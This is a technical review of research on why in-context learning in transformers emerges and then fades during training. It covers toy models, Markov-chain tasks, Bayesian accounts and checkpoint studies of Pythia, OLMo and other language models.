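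L2 regularisation adds the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a constant, to the loss, so it favours small weights. It preserves ICL, which suggests that the ICL circuit needs smaller weights than the stored labels do. With a constant above 0.0001, ICL faded again, but the model also never learned to answer from its weights, so the penalty was probably too strong for either strategy.

Applying the penalty only to the feed-forward layers or the image encoder also reduced the fading, but applying it only to the attention layers did not. Other research suggests that feed-forward layers store much of what a model memorises, so this result fits the idea that stored labels displace ICL.

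Singh and colleagues suspected that the two strategies, ICL and storing labels, compete for space in the internal state that all layers read from and write to. To test this, they trained models on sequences that only one strategy could solve. A wider state consistently helped with storing labels but not with ICL. The gentler decline of ICL in wider models is therefore more likely to come from reduced competition than from better ICL.

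To get closer to language, they replaced the characters with clusters of word vectors from LLaMA, a family of language models. In-context learning was weaker and faded sooner, and from some starting weights it never appeared. But the model still had to label single items, so this is weak evidence about what happens with ordinary text.

### What takes its place

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the fading in a two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers. Each sequence has two labelled characters and a query from the same class as one of them. The 12,800 classes again have fixed labels.

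Singh and colleagues found that the model still uses the prompt at the end of training. In one test, the prompt contains the right label next to a character from the wrong class, and no character from the query's class. The trained model favours the right label over the other label in the prompt 98.7% of the time. When the right label is missing from the prompt, the model produces it only 0.08% of the time, compared with 0.008% by guessing. So the model can use pairings stored in its weights to choose between two labels it sees, but it can hardly recall a label that isn't in the prompt. They call this context-constrained in-weights learning.

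Task learning, the ability to pick up a new pairing from the prompt, fades in these runs. The strategy that replaces it still uses the prompt and is closer to task recognition. This reliance on the prompt may also be why accuracy on the 2023 in-weights test rose so slowly, since that test removes the correct label from the prompt.

Another test swaps the two labels in the prompt, so the model's answer shows whether it used the prompt's pairings or those stored in its weights. The model showed both strategies from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, gradually relying less on the prompt and more on its weights.

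### The parts the two strategies share

In both strategies, second-layer heads attend from the query to one of the labels in the prompt and copy it to the output. The strategies differ in what the first layer adds at each label's position.

- During the ICL phase, first-layer heads copy in the identity of the character just before the label, as in any induction circuit.
- Later, first-layer heads attend to the label itself. Singh and colleagues believe that these heads turn the label into a typical character of its class, which the second layer can match with the query in the same way, though they could not confirm this directly.

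They tested this division between the layers by combining weights from different checkpoints. When they put the final second layer and readout into earlier checkpoints, every checkpoint after the circuit first formed behaved almost as it had before the swap. When they instead held the embeddings and first layer fixed from some checkpoint onwards, the model's behaviour stopped changing. So the switch takes place in the first layer, and the induction heads in the second layer remain after ICL is lost.

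The shared second layer also helps to explain why ICL appears at all if it later fades. When Singh and colleagues randomised the labels from sequence to sequence, so that only ICL could solve the task, the model got stuck on a long loss plateau. It learned ICL quickly when they gave it the second layer and readout from a finished normal run. ICL thus emerges more easily when another strategy is also useful, because learning that strategy helps to build the parts they share.

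But the finished run had gone through an ICL phase, which might have shaped its second layer. To rule this out, they trained a model on sequences that only the later strategy could solve. Its second layer still made ICL learnable if they took it from a point between 9.8 million and 31.5 million sequences into training. Layers taken earlier were probably too undeveloped, and those taken later too specialised. Once the model had fully learned the later strategy, ICL did not appear even when training continued on the normal sequences.

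The later strategy can develop without ICL, though. When the researchers stopped first-layer heads from attending to the previous token, ICL never formed, but the later strategy developed on nearly the same schedule.

### A small loss function that produces fading

Singh and colleagues reproduce these dynamics with a loss over four learned vectors. With single numbers instead of vectors, and targets of 1, it is

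loss = [(1 − abc)² + μ] · (1 − dbc)² + κ(ad)².

Here b and c are the parts that both strategies share, a is the first layer's role in ICL, and d is the first layer's role in the later strategy. κ sets how strongly a and d compete, and μ sets how much worse ICL is than the later strategy once both are fully learned.

When μ and κ are both 0.1, the loss is 0.1 if ICL is complete (a = b = c = 1 and d = 0) and 0 if the later strategy is complete (d = b = c = 1 and a = 0). In the simulations, d is slower to learn because it is a vector of 160 numbers, while a, b and c have 20 each. ICL almost finishes forming before d grows and the competition term drives a back to zero. If μ is 0, ICL can also reach zero loss, and it stays because it is faster to learn.

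This suggested a way to make ICL permanent. The character in the prompt is normally a different drawing from the query, so the match is imperfect, whereas a stored label never varies. Singh and colleagues used the same drawing for both. ICL then persisted in the two-layer model and showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer model like those of the 2023 study. However, the normal 12-layer run hadn't fully lost ICL by the end either. The result supports the 2023 paper's guess that ICL is slightly worse in the long run because the matching is imperfect.

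### Fading in Markov chains

The same pattern occurs in a task without labels. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains with ten symbols. They drew all the sequences from a fixed set of between 4 and 2,048 chains, so a model could memorise the chains, whereas Edelman and colleagues used a new chain for every sequence.

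They describe the models' predictions as a mixture of four strategies. The model can count single symbols or pairs, and it can use the counts directly or use them to identify which training chain produced the sequence. To identify the chain from pairs, it weights each training chain n by

p_n · Π T_n(x_(j−1), x_j),

where p_n is how common the chain is in training, T_n(x, y) is its probability of moving from symbol x to symbol y, and the product runs over all the moves seen so far. It then averages the chains' predictions using these weights.

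Identification can be very precise. If, on average, one chain gives each observed move a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.5, the odds in favour of the first after 50 moves are 1.2^50, or about 9,000 to 1. The model can then use the first chain's exact probabilities. Direct counts are less accurate because a ten-symbol chain has 90 independent probabilities to estimate. But on a chain that wasn't in the training set, direct counts are as accurate as they are on a training chain, while looking for the nearest memorised chain gives bad predictions.

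Fading occurred mainly with 32 to 1,024 chains. With 128 chains, error on both training and new chains dropped sharply at about step 600, when induction heads formed. Error on new chains then rose, while error on training chains kept falling. The model had switched from counting pairs directly to using them to identify memorised chains.

Two further results support this interpretation. Park and colleagues used only training chains to estimate how much the model relied on each strategy, and these estimates predicted the rise and fall in error on new chains. They could also reconstruct the training chains' probabilities from feed-forward neurons after the model had gone back to identifying chains, but not while it was counting pairs directly.

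### When does memorising become worthwhile?

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for when the preference should flip. It treats a trained model as a mixture of two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor, M, assumes that every sequence comes from one of the tasks in the training set. The generalising predictor, G, assumes only that the task comes from the broader distribution that the researchers drew the training tasks from.

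In their simplest setting, each task is an urn with a certain mix of coloured balls, and the model's input is a series of draws. M picks the training urn that best fits the draws, or averages over several plausible ones. G estimates the mix from the colours drawn so far. The other two settings are linear regression and a labelling task.

The log odds of M over G are

η(N, D) = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β.

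- N is the number of training steps and D is the number of different training tasks.
- ΔL(D) is the average loss of G on the training tasks minus that of M, so it is positive when memorising fits better.
- ΔK(D)^β stands for ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β). K_M and K_G are the complexities of the two predictors, estimated as the size of each predictor's code and data after compression. β sets how much complexity counts.
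- α describes how training slows down. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that the loss approaches its final value in proportion to 1/N^α.
- γ is a constant that depends on the training set-up.

The model's prediction is then σ(η) · M + (1 − σ(η)) · G, where σ(η) = 1/(1 + e^(−η)). An ideal Bayesian learner would gain the same amount of evidence from every training sequence. A network learns less efficiently, so the formula replaces N with a smaller effective amount, γN^(1−α).

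As an invented example, let α = 0.5, γ = 1, ΔL = 0.1 and ΔK^β = 20. Then η = 0.1√N − 20.

| Training steps | Evidence for M from better fit | Penalty for complexity | η | Weight on M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 20 | −10.0 | 0.005% |
| 30,000 | 17.3 | 20 | −2.7 | 6% |
| 40,000 | 20.0 | 20 | 0 | 50% |
| 50,000 | 22.4 | 20 | 2.4 | 91% |
| 90,000 | 30.0 | 20 | 10.0 | 99.995% |

As in the Bayesian trade-off behind the local learning coefficient, the better fit eventually outweighs the extra complexity. Setting η to zero gives the time of the switch:

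N* = [ΔK^β / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

If more training tasks doubled the penalty to 40 and halved the fit advantage to 0.05, the switch would move from 40,000 steps to 640,000. In the urn setting, Wurgaft and colleagues found that the time to the switch grows faster than the number of tasks, and the last two switches they measured came later than the formula predicted. If G and M make almost the same predictions, ΔL approaches zero and the switch may never happen.

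The formula has only three fitted constants (α, β and γ), yet it closely matches the predictions of real transformers. In the regression setting, it explains an average of 97% of the variance across many combinations of model width, context length and task size. This close fit doesn't show that a network performs Bayesian inference when it trains. Wurgaft and colleagues also call the assumption that compressed size is linked to difficulty for a transformer a crucial limitation.

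### Where the explanations agree and differ

All of these studies trace fading to a solution that fits recurring training tasks better than ICL does. ICL persists when memorising has no such advantage, which is the case when μ is zero in the toy loss of Singh and colleagues (2025) and when ΔL is zero in the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues.

The formula also covers cases that a conflict between two roles of a first layer below the induction heads can't explain. In the urn setting, estimating the mix of colours only requires counting, so a one-layer transformer does ICL without ever forming induction heads, and its ICL still fades. But the formula describes only the model's predictions, not how it computes them. It has no term for the help that ICL gets from parts built for another strategy, so it doesn't predict that ICL would be harder to learn when it is the only solution.

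Park and colleagues' account falls between these two. They identify the competing strategies and some of the neurons involved, but they have to fit new mixing weights for every checkpoint, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues' formula can predict behavior in conditions that weren't used to fit it.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) questions whether there are two separate solutions. In its analysis, keeping only the simplest mathematical terms of the memorising solution gives roughly the generalising one. On this view, training moves the model towards memorising throughout, and ICL appears while the model is still underfitted. This would explain why ICL comes first. This explanation is harder to apply to the two-layer transformer, where first-layer heads change what they attend to instead of adding detail to an existing computation.

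The effect of model width is also unsettled. In the 2023 experiments, a wider internal state made ICL fade more slowly. In the Markov chain task, a model with an internal state four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before counting pairs became dominant, because it memorised more easily. Wurgaft and colleagues likewise found that wider feed-forward layers favour memorising. Extra width may both reduce competition for space and make memorising easier, and which effect is stronger may depend on the task. It is therefore unclear from small runs whether larger models should lose ICL sooner.

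### When to expect fading

ICL should fade under three conditions:

1. A memorising solution fits the training data better than ICL, even after any penalty on large weights.
2. The model learns that solution more slowly than ICL. Otherwise ICL never becomes dominant in the first place.
3. The same tasks recur often enough for the model to memorise them before training ends.

Two of the experiments show roughly how much repetition was enough for ICL to fade. In the two-layer labelling model, ICL faded at around 20 million sequences, when each class had been the query about 1,600 times. In the Markov chain task with 64 chains, it began to fade after about 1,000 steps, when the model had seen an average of 2,000 sequences from each chain.

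In several kinds of small run, at least one condition doesn't hold and ICL shows no fading.

| Setting | Why memorising doesn't take over |
|---|---|
| Labels change at random in every sequence | There are no fixed pairings to store |
| Every sequence comes from a new Markov chain | No chain recurs |
| The prompt contains the exact drawing used as the query | Stored labels no longer fit better |
| Moderate L2 regularisation | The penalty on larger weights outweighs the better fit |
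| 2,048 ten-symbol Markov chains | There are too many chains to memorise during the run |

The standard training run in *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) uses about 410 million prompts, each with its own rule for assigning labels. The tasks never recur, and there are far too many for the model to store.

This list excludes runs in which ICL never forms, such as runs with one-layer models on the labelling task, which learn only the later strategy, and runs with two-layer models on 1,600 classes with five drawings of each. With two-symbol Markov chains, memorising is so easy that counting pairs almost never becomes dominant, even with 2,048 chains.

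A run may also show no fading because it was too short, as the 500,000-step runs of Chan and colleagues were. Wurgaft and colleagues found that even with many tasks, their models kept drifting slowly towards memorising. They take this as evidence against an earlier claim that, above some number of tasks, further training only brings a model closer to the generalising solution. ICL can also return after fading, as Singh and colleagues (2025) saw in one two-layer model with feed-forward layers.

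## Does in-context learning fade in large language models?

In the large training runs that researchers have checked, ordinary few-shot ability doesn't seem to fade permanently. The clearest lasting decline is in a much narrower ability: as training goes on, Pythia 1.4B gets worse at a simple logical argument when one of the argument's terms is a token that never occurred in training. Some other abilities fluctuate after trillions of tokens, and some are still improving.

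### What toy runs predict for web text

In toy runs, ICL fades when stored answers fit the training data better than answers taken from the prompt, take longer to learn, and come up often enough to memorise. Web text meets these conditions only in part. Developers usually train a model on each document about once, but facts recur across documents. Thousands of pages mention that Paris is the capital of France, so a model can eventually store that fact and no longer need the prompt for it. But a character like Zorbel Quint may appear in a single story, and a model that hasn't seen the name before has to get the surname from the prompt. New names and tasks keep appearing throughout training, so using the prompt remains useful.

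Text is also bursty, which should slow any fading. Singh and colleagues compared their 2023 runs with earlier ones and found that ICL peaked higher and declined more gradually when more of the training sequences were bursty.

*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a theory of which inputs fading should affect. Its model combines two predictors. One memorises an answer for each query and does not use the prompt. The other averages the labels in the prompt, giving more weight to those whose items resemble the query. For each input, training favours whichever predictor has the lower loss.

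With C possible labels, the memorising predictor's loss on a query it has seen N times exceeds the best possible loss by at most about

(C − 1)/2 · ln N / N.

For ten labels, that is 0.21 nats after 100 sightings and 0.004 nats after 10,000. The prompt-based predictor always gives some weight to irrelevant labels, so with one irrelevant label among eight and the paper's other illustrative settings, its loss can't fall below about 0.028 nats. If a query's correct label never changes, memorising therefore has the lower loss after roughly 1,100 sightings at the latest.

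So the theory predicts that ICL fades one input at a time, starting with the most common. Chan, Chen and colleagues saw this pattern in small transformers, which they trained on five common and five rare classes and then tested on prompts with swapped labels. As the training set grew, the models stopped following the prompt sooner for common classes than for rare ones. With 95 rare classes, ICL lasted longer, and with noisy enough inputs it didn't fade at all.

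On handwritten characters, with 20 common and 1,603 rare classes, ICL never appeared for the common classes, while for the rare ones it appeared and then faded. By the end of training, an average rare class had come up about 200 times, which the common classes reached within the first 200 updates.

When every prompt contained a useful example and both strategies could solve the task perfectly, in-context learning lasted through millions of updates on synthetic data, but on the characters it weakened without disappearing.

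Pretraining gives memorising an advantage because at the start of a document there is no context to use, and only stored knowledge helps. Chan, Chen and colleagues suggest that this could lead a model to use stored knowledge on similar inputs too, even where the prompt would do equally well. A large model might then rely less on its prompt for familiar subjects while still using it for new ones.

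### Eight memorised addresses

They also tested whether memorising can override a prompt in Google's Gemini Nano 1, a language model with 1.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on eight questions about where someone lives. Four used real names and cities, such as Kaitlyn in Kingston, and four used invented strings. Then they told the model in the prompt that each person lived in "Kjheergg" and asked the questions again.

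Before fine-tuning, the model answered "Kjheergg" all eight times. Afterwards, four of its eight answers were "Kjheergg", two were the memorised city, and two were garbled and matched neither. When the prompt named Toronto instead, the fine-tuned model almost always followed the prompt.

This shows that training can make a language model ignore information it previously used. But fine-tuning on eight facts is far more concentrated than pretraining. The test also covered only those eight people, so it doesn't show whether the model became worse at using prompts about other people. The contrast with Toronto suggests that the strangeness of "Kjheergg" was also part of the problem.

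### Tokens the model has never seen

The best evidence of fading during pretraining also involves strange tokens. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) study structural in-context learning, which is ICL that still works when a token in the prompt has an untrained, random embedding (the vector that represents the token when it enters the network). For example, a reader can tell from the sentence "the gluck is wug" that "gluck" is a noun and "wug" an adjective. Anand and colleagues call ICL with ordinary, trained embeddings conditional ICL.

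Their first test used the MultiBERTs, a set of repeat training runs of BERT. At each checkpoint, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal state as input, to tell nouns from adjectives in ordinary sentences. They then tested it on sentences like "The dog is happy", with random vectors in place of "dog" and "happy". Averaged over three runs, accuracy rose sharply early in training and then fell to chance.

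Two further results suggest that the models came to rely more on stored information. In sentences with misplaced words, such as "The happy is dog", the probe's classifications increasingly matched a word's usual part of speech rather than the one implied by its position. The benefit of context, measured by how much better a probe did on the seventh layer than on the embeddings alone, also shrank. It shrank faster for common words than for rare ones, as the theory of Chan, Chen and colleagues would predict.

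The decline doesn't show that the model has stopped computing a word's part of speech from context, though. The probe is trained on ordinary words, and once their embeddings encode part of speech, it can learn to classify them with little use of contextual information. It could then fail on random vectors even if the model still computes that information.

The second test avoids the problem because it uses the model's own predictions. Anand and colleagues gave Pythia 1.4B syllogisms of this form:

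```
All X are Y.
All Y are Z.
Therefore, all X are
```

The right answer was Z. The test compared the probability of Z with that of Y, so a model with no preference would score 50%. X, Y and Z were all letters of the alphabet in the ordinary version, while the other version replaced X with an unseen token.

They tested the model at step 0 and then every 5,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 141,000, nearly the end of training. With ordinary letters, accuracy kept improving until it was almost perfect. With an unseen token, it rose early on and then fell below chance. This decline persisted across checkpoints while the same model was getting better at the ordinary version of the task. The result is an average over three trials, but all three come from one training run.

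Conditional ICL can survive when structural ICL disappears. Anand and colleagues also trained a small transformer on the labelling task from earlier studies of fading, but with learned token embeddings in place of images. The model lost the ability to use random tokens but could still learn new labels for tokens it knew. In another toy task, L2 regularisation didn't prevent the loss of structural ICL, although Singh and colleagues had found that it preserved ordinary ICL.

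### Lost ability or unfamiliar input?

The decline has another possible explanation. At the start of training, every embedding is random, so an unseen token looks like any other. Training then moves the embeddings of real tokens into a particular range and arrangement, and the later layers adapt to them. An unseen token's embedding is still random, so it ends up outside that range. The model may still be able to infer a conclusion from its prompt, but fail because its layers can't process that embedding.

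Several of Anand and colleagues' results support this explanation. In their toy model, the trained embeddings of nouns and adjectives formed separate clusters, far from the random vectors. Structural ICL disappeared at the same time as it became possible to identify a word's part of speech from its embedding.

They prevented the decline by resetting all the embeddings to random values every 1,000 steps, a method called active forgetting. Resetting them only during the first part of training also worked, and let the model memorise common tokens afterwards. These results don't show which explanation is right, because resets keep random vectors familiar but also force the model to rely on context. However, structural ICL in models trained with resets worked well only on vectors drawn from the same distribution as the resets. It failed on vectors drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and generalised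 only partly to a normal distribution with a larger mean and spread.

The strongest evidence comes from GPT-2 large. Anand and colleagues fine-tuned it for 2,000 steps on Wikipedia text, replacing about 10% of the tokens with random embeddings at each step. After every update, they restored the original embedding matrix, so the model kept everything stored there.

| GPT-2 large | Accuracy with an unseen token | Accuracy with ordinary letters |
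|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2% | 93.3% |
| After fine-tuning with random embeddings | 92.7% | 92.3% |

Fine-tuning on the same text without random embeddings left accuracy on unseen tokens well below chance. The model could already complete ordinary syllogisms, and the fine-tuning text was not a set of logic exercises, so the simplest explanation is that fine-tuning with random embeddings taught it to process random vectors. Fine-tuning may instead have rebuilt a more general way of doing the task, but that would require a larger change to the model.

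An accuracy of 2% also shows that GPT-2 was using the prompt, since a model with no preference between Y and Z would score 50%. GPT-2 almost always chose Y, which followed "X are" in the first line. An induction head would produce this error by copying that token, but so would a tendency to repeat frequent tokens, because Y occurs twice in the prompt and Z only once.

Researchers could separate the explanations in Pythia by replacing X with an artificial vector that has the same average, length and spread as the trained embeddings but belongs to no token. If accuracy recovered at late checkpoints, the decline would come mainly from unfamiliar inputs, but if it stayed below chance, the model would have come to depend on information stored about particular tokens.

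The decline also matters less in practice because a tokenizer splits a new name like Zorbel into fragments that the model has seen many times. But some tokens in the vocabulary hardly ever occur in the training text. Models sometimes can't repeat these tokens when asked, and Anand and colleagues suggest that the loss of structural ICL may explain this. The weaker copying of rare tokens in Pythia may be a mild form of the same problem.

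### Recognising a task and learning one

Most few-shot prompts contain only familiar tokens, so whether ICL fades in ordinary use depends more on tests like those in Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*. They compared two abilities, task recognition and task learning, on 16 classification datasets. Each prompt had 16 examples, with one of three kinds of label:

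- Correct labels, which allow the model to use both abilities.
- Random labels from the right set, such as "positive" and "negative" assigned by chance to film reviews. The pairings carry no information, so a model can do well only by recognising the task.
- Abstract labels, such as one symbol for every positive review and another for every negative one. The labels have no useful meaning of their own, so the model has to learn the pairings from the examples.

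The study covers Pythia models of six sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, OLMo 7B, Amber 7B, CrystalCoder 7B, Baichuan2 7B and MiniCPM 2B. Wang, Tang and colleagues tested 16 evenly spaced checkpoints of each model, as well as the final version.

They say the two abilities compete between two checkpoints if one accuracy rises and the other falls, both by more than one percentage point. The intensity of the competition is the loss divided by the gain. For example, if accuracy with random labels falls from 50% to 47% while accuracy with abstract labels rises from 40% to 42%, the intensity is 3/2 = 1.5.

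By this measure, every model showed some competition. It appeared in 37.5% of intervals in Pythia 6.9B and OLMo 7B, and 56% in MiniCPM. In the Pythia models, competition started earlier as size increased but was less intense on average, except in the 1B model. Wang, Tang and colleagues suggest that larger models have enough capacity for both abilities. Similarly, wider toy models lost ICL more slowly in the 2023 experiments.

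They also found that models with more intense competition ended training with lower few-shot accuracy. The correlation was −0.591, so differences in intensity account for about 35% of the variance in final accuracy. This doesn't show that competition harms ICL, because larger Pythia models have less intense competition and generally score higher, so size alone could produce much of the correlation. The sample is also very small. Even if the correlation was calculated from all eleven models, one this strong would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

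### Opposite movements and lasting declines

Competition in this sense is weak evidence of fading. Two accuracies that fluctuate independently will move in opposite directions about half the time. The one-point threshold lowers that share by an unknown amount, so the 56% in MiniCPM may reflect some real competition, but independent fluctuation is enough to explain 37.5%.

The measure also depends on how many checkpoints the researchers sample. For Pythia 6.9B, the share of competing intervals was 12.5% with eight checkpoints, 37.5% with 16 and 53% with 32. For MiniCPM, it fell from 62.5% to 56% to 37.5%. Wang, Tang and colleagues conclude that competition exists whatever the number of checkpoints. That is true by their definition, but a lasting trend would look similar at all three spacings.

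The measure can even lead to the wrong conclusion about fading. If the two accuracies kept alternating, moving three points in opposite directions in one interval and back in the next, all 16 intervals would count as competition, although neither accuracy would have changed by the end of the run. If accuracy with abstract labels instead fell by 0.9 points in every interval, it would drop by more than 14 points over the run, but no interval would count as competition.

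We could conclude that task learning fades only if accuracy with abstract labels peaked and then stayed well below that peak for many checkpoints. Wang, Tang and colleagues report no such general decline. They say that accuracy with correct labels is highest at the end of training, although the two abilities usually peak at different times. For MiniCPM and CrystalCoder, the final accuracy also reflects a change in the training data.

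An experiment by Wang, Tang and colleagues gives some idea of how much a model loses after those separate peaks. They combined the predictions of two Pythia 1B checkpoints, the best at task recognition (measured with random labels) and the best at task learning (measured with abstract labels). With correct labels, the combination reached 56.3% accuracy, compared with 44.6% for the final 1B model and 51.7% for Pythia 12B. But combining two randomly chosen 1B checkpoints gave 52.7%, so most of the gain came from combining predictions, and only 3.6 points came from choosing the best checkpoints.

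### Swings after trillions of tokens

Newer models can be tested much later in training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of Olmo 3 and Apertus, another model family with public checkpoints. They left out the later stages with special data mixtures to remove a confound that affects many other comparisons. In three of their tests, the task in the prompt competed with a tempting alternative.

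| Test | Examples in the prompt | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | Positive reviews labelled "negative", and the reverse | The label's usual meaning |
| Repeated answers | Different equations that all have the solution 83 | 83 again |
| Successive answers | Sums whose answers are 1, 2 and 3 | 4 |

Performance on these tests changed suddenly and repeatedly. On one test with successive answers, Olmo 3 32B's accuracy was 81% at 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% at 2.19 trillion and 81.7% at 2.21 trillion. When labels were flipped, models also switched between following the prompt and following the labels' usual meanings. On IMDB film reviews, small models consistently followed the usual meanings, while large ones often followed the prompt.

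Wen and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. Accuracy on ten common datasets stayed stable, so the models had not become worse overall. The swings also appeared in the probabilities of the answers, so an all-or-nothing score didn't cause them. A single further training step hardly changed the results, even with a high learning rate. Averaging the weights of five successive checkpoints made the swings smaller but didn't remove them.

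These swings differ from the fading in toy runs because the model recovers. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow circuits compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training data may determine which ones dominate. This would resemble the competition in toy runs, except that no strategy dominates permanently.

Only the test with flipped labels sets the prompt against stored knowledge. A model that answers "4" after 1, 2 and 3 has still learned from its prompt, but it has learned the wrong pattern. Such a failure means that one form of ICL, copying or counting, has overridden another. The failures also depend on the dataset. A checkpoint that does badly on one set of flipped reviews may do well on another, although results are more consistent across datasets in larger models.

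These swings can mislead studies that use few checkpoints. The collapse to 0% lies between two good results only 40 billion tokens apart. A study that sampled the first good checkpoint and stopped at the bad one would have seemed to show that the ability had disappeared. A fall counts as fading only if it persists across several later checkpoints.

### Abilities that last or keep improving

Simple copying lasts in OLMo 2. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* tracked the 1B model through 4 trillion training tokens and the 7B model through 3.9 trillion. At every checkpoint tested, both models ranked a label first if the prompt had used it repeatedly.

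In a harder version of the task, each label appears only once in the prompt, and the model must find the right one by its class. The 7B model's preference for the right label was positive by 630 billion tokens (+0.86) and remained so at the end of training (+0.72). With only 30 prompts per checkpoint, a difference this small is not evidence of a decline.

The 1B model answered 60 to 73% of these harder prompts with some label at its first three checkpoints, but only 3 to 17% at its last three. It never preferred the right label at any checkpoint, so this lasting fall doesn't show a loss of ICL. The study interprets the fall as the model learning to withhold an answer, which the 7B model already did for most such prompts at its first checkpoint.

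Models' ability to combine rules from the prompt improves very late in training. Yang and colleagues found that OLMo 2 7B was still getting better at this after 3 trillion tokens. In SmolLM3, another model they tested, the requested value became the main influence on the answer, but the closest example later regained some influence. The model still ended training with good accuracy, so a partial return to copying need not mean that the ability fades.

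### Harder to fine-tune is a different problem

Long pretraining can also make a model less adaptable by leaving it more fragile to later changes in its weights. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) calls this "catastrophic overtraining" and reports it in several pretrained models, with both fine-tuning and simple perturbations of the weights. The paper's theoretical analysis implies that the problem is especially severe when the fine-tuning task differs from what the model learned in pretraining.

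ICL doesn't change the weights, so this isn't evidence that it fades. A model could follow new examples in its prompt perfectly and still lose other abilities during fine-tuning, and a model that ignores its prompt might be easy to fine-tune.

Wen and colleagues found a related effect in Olmo 3. They fine-tuned two checkpoints on mathematics and tested them on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens scored 36.3%, and the one at 4.9 trillion scored 29.8%. But they chose these checkpoints because one did well and the other badly on their prompt-based tests. The difference may therefore reflect the swings rather than a steady loss of adaptability with more training.

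### What nobody has tested

The table covers the main abilities that researchers have followed late into training.

| Form of ICL | What happens late in training | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms with an untrained token | Falls below chance | Anand and colleagues, Pythia 1.4B |
| Part of speech of an untrained token | Falls to chance, as measured by a probe | Anand and colleagues, MultiBERTs |
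| Following flipped labels or resisting a misleading pattern | Swings and recovers | Wen and colleagues, mainly Olmo 3 |
| Few-shot classification with correct labels | Stable, or best at the end | Wen and colleagues; Wang, Tang and colleagues |
| Copying a repeated label | Still present after about 4 trillion tokens | *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, OLMo 2 |
| Combining rules from the prompt | Still improving after 3 trillion tokens | Yang and colleagues, OLMo 2 7B |

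Pythia 1B's apparent decline on Xu's random-token test is another possible case of fading. However, the decline may reflect a weakness in that one test, since larger Pythia models still copy random patterns almost perfectly at the end of training.

No one seems to have tested the toy theory's most specific prediction, that ICL should fade first for inputs that are common in the training data. Niu and colleagues' test with swapped capital cities comes closest, but accuracy on it fluctuated heavily, and they did not sort the countries by how often they occur. OLMo's training data is public, so researchers could count how often each fact appears in it, contradict that fact in a prompt, and track the model's answers throughout training. If the theory is right, answers from late checkpoints should match the prompt less and less often for common facts, but continue to match it for rare ones. A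 model may also have good reason to reject a false claim about a well-known capital, so the test should make clear that the prompt describes a fictional world.

The evidence also doesn't cover heavily repeated training data. The Pythia models trained on de-duplicated text made about one and a half passes through it, whereas in one toy model ICL faded after each class had been the query about 1,600 times. A fairer test would train a small language model on the same billion tokens for hundreds of passes and regularly measure its few-shot accuracy with abstract labels. A second model trained on new text for the same number of steps would show whether any decline came from repetition or only from longer training.
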